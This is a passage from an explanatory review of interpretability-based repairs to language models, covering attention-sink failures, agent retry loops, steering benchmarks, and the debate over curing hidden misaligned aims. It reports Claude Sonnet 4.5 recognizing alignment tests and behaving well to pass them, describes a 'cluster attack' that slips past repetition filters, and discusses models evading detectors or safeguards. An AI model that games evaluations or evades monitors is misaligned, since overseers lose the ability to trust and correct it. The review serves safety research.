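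The team also used features to look for gaps in safety training data. They listed safety-related features in Qwen3 8B that the existing examples didn't activate, had another model write requests based on descriptions of those features, and kept only the requests that activated them. They then fine-tuned the model on 4,000 real and 4,000 generated examples:

| Generated examples | Correct overall | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
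|---|---|---|---|
| Written without using features | 72.00% | 20.0% | 36.0% |
| Written to fill the gaps | 77.75% | 24.0% | 20.5% |

The overall score was close to the 78.75% that the model reached with 120,000 real examples. Compared with the other generated examples, the gap-filling data improved the score only by reducing refusals of harmless requests. It also made the model slightly less safe, because more harmful requests succeeded, and this is not visible in the overall score.

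### Repeated words and attention sinks

Models can also fail when a user *wants* them to repeat something. When asked to repeat one word many times, ChatGPT and several Llama models eventually started writing unrelated text. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, traced this failure to a mechanism that models normally need.

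In most language models, many attention heads give the first token far more attention than its content seems to warrant, a pattern called an attention sink. A head's attention weights must add up to one even when it has nothing useful to retrieve, and the first token can take the excess weight without contributing much information. Earlier research found that attention sinks help models write fluently.

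Yona and colleagues found the same two stages in several Llama models and Mistral:

1. The first attention layer marks the first token, giving it a representation that is easy to distinguish from those of later tokens.
2. A neuron in a later feed-forward layer responds to the mark and adds a very large vector to the residual stream. Heads in the following layers then attend to the token.

A long series of identical words disrupts the first stage. The first token in a text can attend only to itself, so an attention head's weighted average is just that token's information. Suppose a prompt has five other tokens before the repeated word, and a head attends to all tokens equally. The repeated word makes up half of the average after five repetitions and 99% after 495, when the result is almost the same as if the word stood alone at the start. Positional information doesn't prevent this, because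 it affects how much weight each token receives but not what the head averages.

The model then treats the repeated words as first tokens and gives them very large vectors too. When the researchers silenced the responsible neurons, the vectors shrank for both the repeated words and the real first token. This confirms the neurons' role, but silencing them would be a risky repair because the model needs the attention sink at the real first token.

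The explanation also predicted a failure that no one had reported. If the first layer can't distinguish identical tokens from a first token, it should also have trouble with very similar tokens. The researchers used this to build a "cluster attack", which creates false attention sinks without repeating any token, so a filter that only looks for repetition would miss it.

Yona and colleagues report that a targeted correction to the mechanism reduces both problems without harming performance on other tasks. The cluster attack strengthens the case for diagnosing the mechanism, because someone who knew only the symptom would probably have chosen the filter.

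### Giving image models a place to store information

Abnormally large vectors also appear in vision transformers such as CLIP, which process images as patches. They occur at patches of plain background, which contain little useful information, so the model can overwrite them with information about the whole image. This misleads anyone who uses the patch tokens to find objects.

Deleting the large vectors could remove information the model relies on. Darcet and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, instead gave the model another place to store that information. They added extra tokens, called registers, that don't correspond to any part of the image, and trained the model with them. Because this changes the architecture, it works with different kinds of training. The abnormally large vectors disappeared from the patches in DeiT-III (trained with labels), OpenCLIP (trained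 with text) and DINOv2 (trained on images alone).

The main drawback of adding registers is that a developer has to retrain the model. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) presents a version that works on existing models without retraining. Researchers are still discussing the remedy. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) reassesses whether different architectures need registers, and *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) argues that registers alone are not enough.

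### Removing a failed command from the input

A fix can also change only the model's input. An AI agent is a language model that acts by calling tools, such as a calendar or a search engine. When a call fails, the software around the model usually adds the call and the error message to the input so that the model can correct itself. Agents still often repeat the failed call.

In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) tested whether small models repeat failed calls because they don't understand error messages. He measured how probable the failed call was before the attempt and after the failure, using six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, in simulated tool use and in the repair of short Python programs. Recording the failure made the call more probable, by an average factor of about 2.8 per token. Among four possible calls, the probability of choosing the failed one rose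 from 6% to 54%. When the models always picked their most probable next token, they reproduced the failed call exactly in 19% of cases, compared with 0% before the failure.

To separate two possible causes, Gumaan also tested a neutral reply that acknowledged the call without revealing whether it had worked:

- copying effect = log P(call after a neutral reply) − log P(call before the attempt)
- message effect = log P(call after the error) − log P(call after a neutral reply)

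The two effects add up to the total change. For example, suppose the log-probability of the call is −20 before the attempt, −6 after a neutral reply and −4 after the error message. The copying effect is 14 and the message effect is 2, so copying accounts for 14/16 of the change, or about 88%.

In the experiments, copying accounted for 83%. The error message had a small effect, and in program repair it made the failed code slightly less probable, so the models weren't just ignoring it. The text of the failed call in the input had a much stronger influence.

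This diagnosis suggests removing or blocking the text of the call, not writing a clearer message. Gumaan compared four remedies:

| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| Replace the call with a description of what went wrong | Removed 76% of the increase and all exact repeats |
| Prevent the model from writing the exact text of a failed call | Blocked exact repeats at no cost in tokens |
| Add an instruction not to repeat the call | Did not reduce repetition |
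| Delete the failed attempt and start again | Made exact repeats 2.6 times as common |

The last result is consistent with the diagnosis. Deleting the attempt removes the text of the failed call, but it also restores the exact input that led to the mistake, so a model that always picks its most probable token will make the same mistake again. The input therefore has to change after a failure, but without including the failed call.

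If only the exact text is blocked, the model could still write a call that differs by one character and fails for the same reason. Fewer repeats also don't guarantee that an agent completes more tasks. Deleting the failed attempt made repeats much more common but didn't change the success rate.

Gumaan identified the cause from the models' output probabilities, not from their activations. His results fit what is known about attention heads that copy earlier text, but he didn't test whether such heads were responsible. He created the failed calls by altering correct ones, for example by leaving out a required argument, so that every model saw the same errors. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but a model may be harder to stop from repeating its own mistakes, because it already assigned them a high probability. The copying effect was weaker in the larger models he tested, so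 the results may not apply to the much larger models behind most commercial agents.

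## Whether the diagnosis did the work and whether the repair lasts

A fix can work even if the diagnosis behind it was wrong or unnecessary. For example, someone who wanted an agent to stop repeating a failed command might have tried deleting that command from the input without first measuring what caused the repetition. Many other repairs might have been found without a diagnosis. A fix can also stop working when the model or its inputs change.

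### Three controls for a repair

One control is to change random parts of the model of equal size and see whether that helps as much as the targeted fix. Transluce's work on the neurons for verses and dates included this control.

"Equal size" needs a careful definition, because one large change can affect a model more than many small ones. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, matched their controls in two ways. Let h be the output of the part they changed and u the change they added. The control v is as long as u, and h + v is as long as h + u:

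v = (u·e)e + ‖u − (u·e)e‖ × d

Here e is h scaled to length one, and d is a random direction of length one perpendicular to h. For example, let h = (4, 0, 0), u = (−1, 2, 0) and d = (0, 0, 1).

- The formula gives v = (−1, 0, 2), and both u and v have length √5.
- The results are h + u = (3, 2, 0) and h + v = (3, 0, 2), and both have length √13.

The two changes differ only in direction. If u repairs the answer and v doesn't, the size of the change can't be the reason.

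Another control is to compare the fix with a simpler method, such as prompting or fine-tuning, to see whether the developer needed the diagnosis at all. A similar control is to compare it with a fix that uses a different method to choose which parts of the model to change. In models with more than a billion parameters, for instance, amplifying the attention heads chosen by patching worked about as well as RASteer.

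The third control is to fix the site in advance and test it on new failures. Researchers who try many places may find one that works by luck. Suppose none of 100 places has a real effect, but each has an independent 5% chance of appearing to help on the examples used. The probability that at least one of them appears to help is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

The researchers have to choose the place first and then test it on newly collected failures, because retesting it on the examples used to choose it would repeat the mistake.

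### How steering compares with a prompt

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, ran the largest comparison between steering and simpler methods. A model has to follow an ordinary instruction while working a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answer. The researchers took 500 concepts from published descriptions of SAE features. A language model then scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept, followed the instruction and read as fluent text. The overall score is

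3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5, and any zero makes the overall score zero. This penalizes steering that forces the concept in but ruins the answer. For each concept and steering method, the researchers chose the steering strength using half of the instructions and tested it on the other half.

The table shows overall scores, averaged over the two layers they tested in each model.

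| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that asks for the concept | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained on examples | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference between two averages | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| SAE feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |

The SAE features did badly, perhaps partly because of their labels. An automatic system wrote the labels, and Wu and colleagues note that it tends to describe single tokens and miss broader ideas. Steering with a mislabeled feature will fail even if the feature does something useful.

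They tried to correct for this by using labeled examples to choose the feature that best detected each concept. The average AUROC for detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell from 0.165 to 0.157. A feature that reliably detects a concept can therefore be a poor way to make the model produce it. Similarly, tracing where a model stores a fact didn't predict the best layer for editing it.

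Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replied that better labels do help. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and matched each tag to the features active on posts with that tag. They also chose a separate steering strength for each feature, as AxBench had done for each concept. In Gemma 2 9B, features for several forums then scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline, though prompting still did better.

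Jørgensen and Hansen's selection of features makes their result look better than a developer should expect. They discarded features that a separate score rated as weak for steering, then kept the 50 best matches between features and tags. AxBench started with the concept and tested how well each method could produce it. A developer with a particular fault to fix also starts with the concept, and can't switch to another that happens to have a good feature. Jørgensen and Hansen don't recommend the method for products, and they describe steering with features as "controlled damage" to the model.

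Tests of SAEs as detectors had similar results. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reported in 2025 that SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike those used for training. Partly for this reason, the team gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority. Kantamneni and Engels (2025) initially found SAEs promising for spotting spurious correlations and poor-quality data, but got similar results with simpler methods. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they write that SAEs repeatedly seemed to offer an advantage that disappeared when they looked harder for a strong baseline.

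These results weaken the case for repairing models with SAEs, but they are weaker evidence against using SAEs for diagnosis. AxBench specifies the concept in advance, and probes need labeled examples of what they should detect. An SAE may still be useful when no one knows which cue a model relies on. Once a researcher has used it to identify the cue, a prompt or improved training data may fix the problem better than the SAE would.

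AxBench also doesn't establish that prompting repairs faults better. It tests whether a method can get a model to work a topic into an answer, which models already learn to do when they are trained to follow instructions, but some of the faults described earlier persisted despite instructions. Karvonen and Marks's hiring prompts all warned against discrimination, but bias remained until they changed the model's activations. Telling an agent not to repeat a failed command didn't work either. For CLIP, however, the simpler method of blurring the text in images worked better than ablating attention heads. A targeted fix therefore has to be compared with simpler methods on the fault itself, rather than judged by a general ranking of methods.

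### A site chosen before the failures

Hu and colleagues chose where in the model to apply a repair, then tested it on failures they collected afterward. They studied Qwen3-32B on multiple-choice reasoning questions and had another model rewrite each question without changing the task, for example by paraphrasing it or adding an irrelevant sentence. The rewrites occasionally changed Qwen's answer from correct to wrong.

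The repair is a transplant like Sandoval's. It replaces the output of an attention or feed-forward layer at the last token of the prompt with that layer's output for the original wording. The correction is the difference between the two outputs.

Their first test failed. They chose the site by its average effect on all rewrites, then tested the repair there on 244 rewrites of questions they hadn't used to choose the site. The average benefit was indistinguishable from zero. Only three of those rewrites had caused errors, and the repair fixed none of them. It did bring the model's later activations about 10% closer to those for the original question, so an internal difference can shrink without the answers improving.

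The earlier data suggested why. Some rewrites had lowered the right answer's lead over its closest competitor, and others had raised it. Restoring the original output increased the lead in the first group and reduced it by about as much in the second, so the effects canceled out.

The researchers therefore chose the site again, this time only by its effect on failures, and selected the attention output of layer 54 of 64. They settled on this site before collecting rewrites of 250 new questions. Of 621 usable rewrites, 27 caused a wrong answer. The repair corrected 13 of the 27, while 108 random changes of the same size corrected none.

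This is some of the best evidence that a diagnosis identified a place that matters, because it combines a matched random control with new failures. But the test was small. The 27 failures came from 21 questions, and each of the three kinds of rewrite produced fewer than the 20 failures the researchers had set as a minimum for firm conclusions. The same model wrote and checked the rewrites, so a few may have changed the question's meaning, and the "wrong" answers to those might have been reasonable.

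The repair also helped only on questions the model had answered wrong. Across all the new questions, its average effect was again too small to distinguish from zero. Using it well would require knowing which answers were wrong and having the original wording, which already produces the right answer.

### Searches that found no mechanism

Hu and colleagues reported their failed attempt along with the successful one. Many papers present only the site that worked, and researchers who find nothing may not publish. The published cases therefore can't be used to estimate how often a search for a mechanism succeeds.

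*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) documents a failed search. The researchers taught small language models simple skills by training 20 input vectors for each skill and leaving the model unchanged. One skill shifts the digits of a number to the left, which turns 26647378 into 66473782. Another swaps neighboring digits, which turns 66473782 into 66747328. Most skills worked almost perfectly alone. When the researchers gave a model two skills at once, its average accuracy was at most 7.6%, compared with 88% to 100% when it applied them in two separate steps.

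This looks like a good candidate for a targeted fix, because the model can do both parts but something prevents it from combining them. The researchers first copied internal states from successful runs into failing ones, choosing the site separately for each case. Accuracy rose by at least 10 percentage points in 19 of 30 cases. Someone who stopped there might have claimed to have found the fault.

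They went on to test more specific explanations:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| One shared site for each model, scored on the first digit only | Beat every control in 7 of 39 cases |
| Ablating the selected sites | No change in 32 of 32 cases |
| Steering | Repaired no cases |
| Blocking attention to the second skill in early layers | Repaired 0 of 22 cases |
| Searching single sites more widely in the 7-billion-parameter model | Worked in 1 of 8 cases, where the researchers had required 4 |
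| Searching bands of layers in the same model | Worked in 1 of 5 cases, where they had required 3 |

None of these tests found a local mechanism sufficient to explain the failure. The researchers suggest that the cause may be spread across the model or lie at a site they didn't test, or that their interventions may have disturbed the computation they were studying. The effects of the 19 successful transplants are real, but like Sandoval's, these transplants may have copied part of the answer into the model.

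Setting a minimum number of successes in advance made the negative result clear. Without that threshold, the one success in eight cases might have become the paper's main example.

### When the symptom disappears because the answer breaks

A repair can also appear to succeed because it damages the model. In one clear example, *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) disabled attention heads in 11 models until their retellings of Cinderella, or instructions for making a sandwich, resembled the speech of people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. The paper judged the resemblance using a classifier trained mainly on transcripts of real speech. The classifier also had a category for scrambled text that people don't produce, such as loops and stray brackets.

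The search found 54 sets of heads that produced the intended kind of impaired speech. To reverse the damage, the researchers calculated a direction by subtracting the average activations on healthy speakers' transcripts from the average on patients' transcripts. They then removed this direction from the residual stream after every layer.

The impaired speech disappeared in 53 of the 54 cases, but 52 of those 53 answers were scrambled text, so at most one model had returned to normal speech. Counting only whether the symptom was gone would give a success rate of 98%.

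Removing a random direction as a control also eliminated the symptom in 50 or 51 cases, so almost any disturbance of this kind was enough. The impaired speech depended on a delicate combination of disabled heads, and most changes replaced that speech with something worse.

Knowing the exact cause didn't make a partial repair safe. The researchers knew which heads they had disabled, and for most of them, restoring that head alone removed the symptom. But the classifier labeled 80% of the resulting answers as scrambled text and 13% as normal speech.

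These faults were artificial, and the obvious repair would be to turn all the heads back on. The lesson for other repairs is that a test should count the answers that become correct, not just those that stop showing the fault. For character traits, where no single answer is correct, researchers need a separate check that the text is still coherent and useful. Even that check can miss damage. The classifier recognized only 51 of the 77 answers produced by steering that human experts judged to be scrambled.

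### Later layers that compensate

Some repairs weaken while the model is still producing its answer, because later layers compensate for an ablated part. McGrath and colleagues (2023) called this the hydra effect, and Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied it in models of several families and sizes under the name self-repair. It can be expressed as

self-repair = (part's direct contribution to the answer's score) − (drop in the score when the part is ablated)

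If a head contributes 3 points to the score but ablating it lowers the score by only 1, later parts of the model have made up the other 2.

The compensation doesn't require any learning. Rushing and Nanda traced some of it to the step that rescales the residual stream before the model calculates its token scores. As a simplified example, suppose the final vector is (3, 4) and the model scales it to length one, which gives (0.6, 0.8). If a researcher turns off the part that wrote the 3, the vector becomes (0, 4), which scales to (0, 1). The second number grows from 0.8 to 1 even though every other part wrote the same values as before.

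Self-repair complicates both diagnosis and repair. During diagnosis, a part may seem unimportant because other parts compensate when it is removed. During the repair, those other parts may restore the behavior the researcher wanted to remove. This is why Jalal-Kamali removed his direction at all 80 layers instead of one. Rushing and Nanda also found that the compensation is usually incomplete and varies between prompts, so an ablation that works on one prompt may be much weaker on another.

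### Mechanisms that stay in place

Ordinary training can leave an unwanted mechanism intact, too. Lee and colleagues (2024) studied a small GPT-2 model before and after preference training, which uses pairs of answers to teach a model to favor the better one. The training made the model's text less toxic, but the neurons that promoted toxic words had hardly changed. The model had learned to avoid activating them.

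For example, suppose a simplified neuron's activation is w·h, or zero when w·h is negative, and that w = (1, 1).

- Before training, the residual stream is h = (1, 0.5), so the activation is 1.5 and the neuron promotes a toxic word.
- Training shifts the residual stream by (−1, −1), to (0, −0.5). Now w·h = −0.5, so the neuron stays off.

The neuron still produces the same output when it is active. Anything that moves the residual stream back, such as an unusual prompt or more training, could activate it again. Lee and colleagues used their diagnosis to bring the toxic behavior back.

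One reason to find the mechanism is that testing a model's answers can't show whether a fix removed the mechanism or only bypassed it. This doesn't show that targeted edits remove mechanisms more reliably than other edits. When Guo and colleagues changed a model's facts about which sports athletes play by editing the parts that causal tracing had ranked highest, probes could still read the original sport from the early layers.

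### Further training

Developers usually train a model again after repairing it, so the repair has to survive that training. Marks and colleagues' profession classifier didn't go back to relying on gender when they retrained it on biased data, but misalignment gradually returned under BLOCK-EM. In long series of weight edits, later edits also erased earlier ones.

In these tests, the new training either rewarded the old fault or consisted of more edits. A routine update poses a different risk, since it may change the model's internal directions without anyone intending it. Suppose a model represents an unwanted trait along a direction f, and a repair removes the old direction r. If the two have a cosine similarity c, the share of the trait's activation along f that remains after the repair is

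1 − c²

Nothing remains when c = 1, 19% remains when c = 0.9, and 64% remains when c = 0.6. A steering repair can therefore lose most of its effect even though the software still applies it in the same way. The developer would have to recalculate the direction and retest the repair after each update.

Experiments with learned skills suggest how specific a trained repair can be. In *When Skills Fail to Compose*, researchers trained each skill alongside fixed copies of other skills, and two Qwen models then combined the skills with median accuracies of 98.0% and 95.3%. When the researchers replaced the fixed copies with new ones that did the same operations and scored at least 90% alone, accuracy fell to 12.7% and 0.5%. The skills had adapted to the particular copies they were trained with. No one had located a mechanism, so the result doesn't measure how long targeted fixes last, but it is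 a reason to retest a repair whenever a part it works with changes.

Repairing a combination could also ruin the skill the researchers edited. When the training used only eight examples of a failed combination, the edited skill's median accuracy on its own was between 0.9% and 23.0%, depending on the model and the training run. When the training also included the skill's original task, accuracy stayed between 88.9% and 99.0%. That version used twice as many examples, so part of the benefit may come from the extra data.

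### New inputs

Hu and colleagues' repair worked on new questions, but only because they calculated a new correction for each one. To test whether the correction contained anything more general, they changed the order of the four answer options and compared equal-sized corrections from different sources. Across four orders, including the original, they counted 37 failures from 23 questions. Fifteen of these were among the 27 failures in the earlier test.

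| Source of the correction | Failures repaired |
|---|---|
| The same question in the same order | 16 of 37 (43%) |
| Another question with the same correct letter | 10 of 148 (7%) |
| Another question with a different correct letter | 4 of 148 (3%) |
| A random direction | 0 of 148 |

The correct letter explains a little of the effect, but most of the effect is specific to the question. The failures also depended on the order. Of the 32 rewrites that caused an error in at least one order, 28 did so in only one, and none did in all four.

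Reusing an old correction could do harm. When the researchers reordered the options but copied in the attention output from the original order, 368 of 1,585 correct answers became wrong, often because the model chose the previously correct letter. The change from copying was typically about five times as large as the proper correction, so its size may explain some of the errors. Even so, a developer couldn't store these corrections and apply them later.

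The experiments on aphasia were designed to cause a fault, but they allow a comparison between disabling heads and adding a direction. The researchers chose the heads by their effect on a single answer and derived the direction from many transcripts. On prompts they hadn't used to set up the interventions, adding the direction produced the intended kind of impaired speech in 67 of 153 answers. Disabling the heads did so in only 1 of 139, though it still damaged the text in other ways. A repair fitted to one output may likewise lose its intended effect on new prompts but keep its side effects.

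Trained repairs also transferred poorly. Training one small Qwen model to combine a skill with several others raised its accuracy on those combinations to 90.4%. When the model had to combine the same skill with one left out of the training, accuracy rose only from 5.7% to 10.4%.

### Larger models

A repair can't be copied directly to a larger model, because the layers, heads and directions are different. Only the procedure for finding the repair can carry over, and the new repair may belong in a different part of the model. Hu and colleagues looked for the layers where changes in activations best predicted that a rewrite would cause an error. These were layers 52 to 54 of 64 in Qwen3-32B and layers 38 to 45 of 60 in Gemma 4 31B. Relative depth therefore isn't a safe guide, even between models of almost the same size.

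AxBench provides a little evidence on how steering changes with scale. The score for prompting rose from 0.71 on the model with 2 billion parameters to 1.07 on the one with 9 billion, while the score for SAE features hardly changed. Larger models may be better at following instructions, which would make prompting a harder baseline to beat as models improve. But two models from one family can't establish a trend, and both are far smaller than the models in most commercial products.

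## Whether these cases answer the diagnosis-without-cure argument

Most of the faults that researchers have repaired, such as a wrong product or unequal interview rates, were easy to see once someone looked for them. People who make the diagnosis-without-cure argument worry about faults that a model hides.

### Three premises

Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, listed reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would kill everyone. In two of them, he assumed for the sake of argument that researchers can read a model's internals. His reasoning rests on three premises:

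1. A reading of the internals may show that a model has a dangerous aim.
2. Knowing about the aim doesn't tell anyone how to build a model without it.
3. Training a model until the reading looks normal may hide the aim instead of removing it.

For the second premise, he imagines developers who learn that a medium-strength model is planning to kill them. Knowing this wouldn't let them build a stronger model that isn't planning to, and if they refused to run theirs, a competitor could build a dangerous one a couple of years later.

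Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *Why not just read the AI's thoughts?*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explain why such an aim might be hard to remove. A capable model is good at noticing and using advantages in many areas. If its preferences differ from its operators', getting around the operators is one more advantage, and the model would notice it with the same mechanisms that make it useful. They compare this with hallucination, in which a model confidently makes up an answer. Engineers don't know exactly which mechanisms cause hallucination, so they can't remove them, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect deception to be even harder to remove. Editing methods such as ROME don't refute this, because they correct one answer at a time without removing the tendency to make things up.

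Yudkowsky summarizes the third premise in a sentence: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." An invented example shows how this could happen. Let a be the strength of a dangerous aim along some direction in the model's activations, and let c be the cosine similarity between that direction and the one a detector measures. Then

detector reading = a × c

At first a = 4 and c = 1, so the reading is 4. The developers add a penalty to the training objective, and the reading falls to 1. Training may have weakened the aim to a = 1, or it may have left a at 4 and moved the aim to a direction where c = 0.25, which satisfies the penalty equally well. If the aim helps the model earn reward, weakening it reduces that reward, but moving it may not.

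In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky writes that training against a detector partly produces better thoughts and partly produces bad thoughts that are harder to detect. He thinks aligning a powerful model is possible in principle, but argues that researchers won't manage it in time because they can't learn from a first failure that kills everyone.

### Why existing repair methods might not apply

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie reached a similar conclusion in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), where he discusses a 2018 study of a model that generates pictures of churches. The researchers marked the trees in the pictures, then found and ablated the units most responsible for those regions, and the trees disappeared. Segerie argues that no one could do this with deception, because a deceptive model's outputs look like an honest model's, so there is nothing to mark.

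The claim that a dishonest model behaves just like an honest one is too strong as a general rule, because a model that never behaved differently would do no harm. But the difference may not appear in any test that developers can run beforehand. They would then be unable to take the usual first step of a repair, which is to compare inputs on which the model fails with inputs on which it doesn't.

Segerie has a related doubt about steering. He asks what would happen if someone gave a deceptive model a joyful prompt and a sad one and subtracted the activations. In simplified form:

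- joyful prompt: deception + joy
- sad prompt: deception + sadness
- difference: joy − sadness

The difference between two groups' average activations can only contain what differs between the groups. If a model is deceptive in both groups but joyful in only one, the deception cancels out, and steering with the result might just produce a joyful deceptive model. Karvonen and Marks could find a direction for race because they knew to vary the applicant's race. Finding a direction for a hidden aim this way requires inputs on which the aim is active and similar inputs on which it isn't.

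There might also be nothing to find at the time of the test. Segerie quotes Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, who points out that a model doesn't need an existing plan to seize power when it gets the chance. Similarly, a robot that cleans a factory has no plan for what to do in a jungle. A scan can't show a plan that the model hasn't made, which is a problem for the first premise as well as for any cure.

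Segerie says at the start of his essay that he deliberately erred toward claims that are too strong. He prefers prevention, for example by training models to reason in ordinary English that people can monitor. In a comment on the essay, Richard Ngo objects that Segerie judges new research the wrong way, because breakthroughs open up uses that people can hardly imagine beforehand. Ngo may be right, but a cure that no one can yet describe isn't evidence against the second premise.

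### Scan, treat and scan again

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, compares interpretability to a medical scan. A doctor uses a scan to diagnose a disease, prescribes a drug, and scans the patient again to see whether the drug is working. For a model, the drug would be an existing training method, so interpretability wouldn't have to provide the cure.

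He accepts much of the third premise. In a footnote, he recommends treating interpretability like a set of hidden test questions. Developers of important models should be very reluctant to train on interpretability results, because the model could learn to look good on the tests. Even using the results to decide what to change in training makes them less reliable, though more slowly. By this standard, BLOCK-EM and SASFT, which penalize features during training, would be risky ways to remove a dangerous aim from a commercial model.

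The value of a second scan depends on how well the treatment works. Suppose each attempt at treatment removes the aim with probability c, and the scan misses a remaining aim with probability m. If the scan never raises a false alarm and the developers start again until it comes back clean, the probability that the model they accept still has the aim is

(1 − c)m / (c + (1 − c)m)

| Treatment works (c) | Scan misses a remaining aim (m) | Accepted model still has the aim |
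|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 9% |
| 1% | 10% | 91% |
| 50% | 100% | 50% |

The scan is equally good in the first two rows, but the outcomes are nearly opposite. In the last row, the model has learned to pass the scan, so a clean result is uninformative. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate that Amodei's reply holds only if developers already have a treatment that often works, as well as a reliable scan. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that developers have such a treatment.

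The formula also assumes that each attempt is independent of the last. Segerie quotes Charlie Steiner, who doubts this because developers who retrain a model without understanding what went wrong will probably get the same bad result. An explanation of the fault could therefore help developers decide what to change when they retrain, even if no one edits the part of the model it identifies.

Amodei's best practical example concerns diagnosis. One team at Anthropic deliberately put a flaw into a model, and other teams had to work out what it was. Several succeeded, some of them using interpretability tools, but the exercise didn't test whether they could remove the flaw. Amodei's forecasts are also about diagnosis. He would bet strongly that interpretability will be able to reliably diagnose problems in very advanced models within five to ten years, but he worries that such models will arrive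 sooner.

In *On Optimism for Interpretability*, the interpretability company Goodfire describes a more ambitious goal of tracing problems to their root causes and fixing them with precise edits to the model. Achieving it would contradict the second premise, but it is still a goal, and Goodfire has a commercial interest in it.

### Getting by with partial understanding

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer models. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues argue that a partial understanding of a model can be enough to solve important problems. They recommend choosing a measurable task, trying the simplest methods first and judging the work by its results.

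Their main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. In the company's usual alignment tests, the rate of misaligned behavior had dropped to zero. The model had become much better at recognizing tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Anthropic's researchers then used a single pair of contrasting prompts to calculate a direction for awareness of being tested, and subtracted it while the model ran. With this change, about 8% of the model's behavior in the tests was misaligned.

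This case is the most relevant to the argument because it involves a commercial model that behaved better when it recognized a test. It also weakens Segerie's objection, because the test results showed no visible difference until the researchers produced one with an intervention.

But subtracting the direction only improved the test. It revealed misaligned behavior without removing its cause, so it is closer to a better diagnosis than to a cure. The intervention also only partly suppressed the awareness, so the true rate could be higher than 8%. Steering can disrupt a model too, so some of the bad behavior might be a side effect. Nanda and colleagues call telling these possibilities apart a core difficulty of this kind of work.

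The papers on these cases don't present interpretability as a complete solution. Nanda had already argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that it should be one layer of defense among several, and that even then it won't provide high reliability. Two safeguards that each miss 20% of problems would together miss only 4% if they failed independently. But a model that knows about both could look for actions that neither would catch, which could bring the combined miss rate much closer to 20%.

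Commenters on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* disagreed about whether partial protection answers the argument. One complained that whole parts of the field no longer try to solve misalignment. Another replied that they didn't expect anything to "solve" it but thought that modest measures could greatly reduce the risk. They disagreed about what the cure has to achieve. An imperfect repair is very valuable if it lowers the chance of disaster from 10% to 5%, but it may change little if disaster is nearly certain without a fundamental advance, as Yudkowsky believes.

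*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a later critique, raises the opposite concern. If researchers judge interpretability only by whether an intervention beats simpler methods, they will keep the work that passes this test and drop the work that produces understanding. They might then have fixes that work on today's models without knowing why, and so without knowing when they will stop working.

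### Testing three versions of the claim

The diagnosis-without-cure argument can mean that finding a mechanism never leads to a fix, that it rarely leads to a general fix, or that it won't lead to a fix for a capable model that conceals its aims. Three of the documented fixes, which involve arithmetic, biased hiring decisions and a character trait, show how much these versions differ.

Diagnosis can lead to a cure. Bai and colleagues found that a small transformer couldn't multiply because it wasn't keeping a running sum, trained it to predict that sum, and raised its accuracy from under 1% to 99%. Karvonen and Marks reduced racial and gender bias to below 2.5 percentage points by changing activations along two directions. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's BLOCK-EM penalized 20 features while a model learned to give bad advice, which cut the misalignment that spread to unrelated questions by an average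 of 93%. The multiplication repair lacked controls, but in the other two cases the fix clearly acted on what the researchers had located. Few critics would be surprised by these successes, however. Yudkowsky, for example, expects patches to work on weaker models and fail later.

These cases much more strongly support the claim that diagnosis rarely leads to a *general* cure. The running-sum objective is useful only for multiplication. BLOCK-EM carried over to other kinds of bad advice, but its effect faded with longer training. The hiring repair generalized best, since it carried over from artificial scenarios to real resumes.

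The hiring repair comes close to fixing one fault on many kinds of input. A repair that fixed many kinds of fault, including ones no one has identified, would be far more useful, but none of the three does this. The procedure can be reused for new faults, although someone has to notice and diagnose each one.

None of the three repairs tests the claim about capable models that conceal their aims. The repaired models were all far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and no one had reason to think any of them was trying to keep its fault.

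BLOCK-EM provides indirect evidence about the third premise, because its penalty trains against an interpreted feature. Longer training produced a way around the penalty without any intention by the model to evade it, which supports Yudkowsky's warning. But the large initial reduction was a real change in the model's answers, which fits his concession that such training also does some good.

The researchers knew to look for more features to penalize because the model's answers had visibly worsened. If the model had kept giving good answers during tests, they would have had no reason to search again.

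### What a concealed aim would lack

The three repairs had advantages that developers might not have with a concealed aim.

| | Multiplication | Hiring | Bad advice | Concealed aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom | Wrong products | Unequal interview rates | Harmful answers to unrelated questions | Possibly none during tests |
| Right answer | Known for every digit | Same decision for matched resumes | Easy for a grader to judge | Unclear, since an honest model may behave the same way |
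| Cause | No running sum | Use of race or gender | Training on a narrow set of bad examples | Possibly tied to general abilities |
| Resistance to correction | None | None | None by the model, but the data rewarded the fault | Possible |

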